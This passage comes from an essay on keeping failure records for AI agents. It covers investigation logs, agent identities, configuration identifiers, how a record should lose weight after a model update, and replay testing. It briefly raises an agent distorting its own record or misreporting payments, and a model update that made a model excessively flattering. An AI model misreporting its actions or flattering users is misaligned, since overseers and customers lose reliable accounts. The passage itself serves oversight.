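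To find the cause of a failure, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep these and share them with investigators on request. The EU will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough to investigate the Medicare breach or the Philadelphia tip after the developer noticed it.

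An independent investigator would have less reason than the vendor to blame the customer. The October practices also recommend that people verify the key facts and that AI models from a different family cross-check them. These checks should reduce the bias that METR and Redwood noticed in the OpenAI model they used. Investigators can't examine every wrong payment this closely, so they would have to concentrate on serious or repeated failures.

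### Attaching the record to an agent

Airlines can find a pilot's record by certificate number. Some security specialists want agents to have identities too. In TechRadar, the executive from Mitiga recommends that companies give each agent its own short-lived credential, which they can cancel, and keep a list of every agent's owner, access rights and underlying model. The NIST workshop also discussed better control of the accounts and permissions that agents use.

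Credentials like these help a company find out which agent did something. They are less useful for keeping a long-term failure record, because a company can start a new copy of an agent with a new credential in seconds. If staff attach a failure only to the old credential, the new copy's record will not show it.

A more durable identifier would describe the whole configuration: the model and its version, standing instructions, connecting software, tools and permissions. Unlike a pilot's failed test, which is evidence about that pilot, one agent's failure is evidence about every copy with the same configuration. This makes the record more useful to other deployers, provided the developer tells them when their configuration matches.

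Someone also has to keep the agent from distorting the record. The TechRadar article recommends relying on logs from the system that received the agent's actions, and treating the agent's account as a claim to check. In the finance manager's case, the bank's list of payments is better evidence than the agent's report of what it paid.

### When the model changes

A developer may replace the model before anyone finishes investigating its failures. The old record then becomes harder to interpret, even if the product keeps the same name.

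In April 2025, an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Customers relying on a clean record from before the update would have had no warning. In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made it bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record that listed only the model's version would not have shown the cause.

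So a failure record should lose some of its weight when the system changes, but not all of it. Return to the invented systems of the earlier section, one in ten of which is unsafe. One failure in ten jobs raised the chance that a system is unsafe to 42%. Suppose its successor has a 50% chance of being exactly as safe or unsafe as the old system, and otherwise is like a new system about which the manager knows nothing. The chance that the successor is unsafe is then:

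0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 10% = 26%

The successor's risk on its next job is about 1.7%, compared with 2.4% for the old system and 0.95% for an unknown one. If the manager's limit is 2%, she can go ahead unless she thinks there is more than about a 73% chance that the successor has kept the old system's character. That belief may be reasonable when a developer has changed little, or has trained the new model in the same way that produced the fault.

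Good records also lose value when a system is updated. If the old system had completed 100 jobs without a failure, the chance that it was unsafe would be about 0.1%. With the same 50% assumption, the chance that its successor is unsafe would be about 5%. A manager who has relied on an agent for months may therefore need to supervise it closely again after an update, even though she has never seen it fail.

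She could reduce this uncertainty by testing the new version under the conditions of an old failure, in an isolated copy of her system. The October practices similarly recommend replaying an incident to check that stronger controls would have caught it. Both tests are possible only if the failure record includes enough detail to recreate what the agent saw and which tools it had.

One successful replay would not prove much, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, a problem also noted at the NIST workshop. A fault that appears in one run in 20 would often not show up in ten runs, like the failures of the unsafe systems in the example. The manager would need about 60 clean runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.
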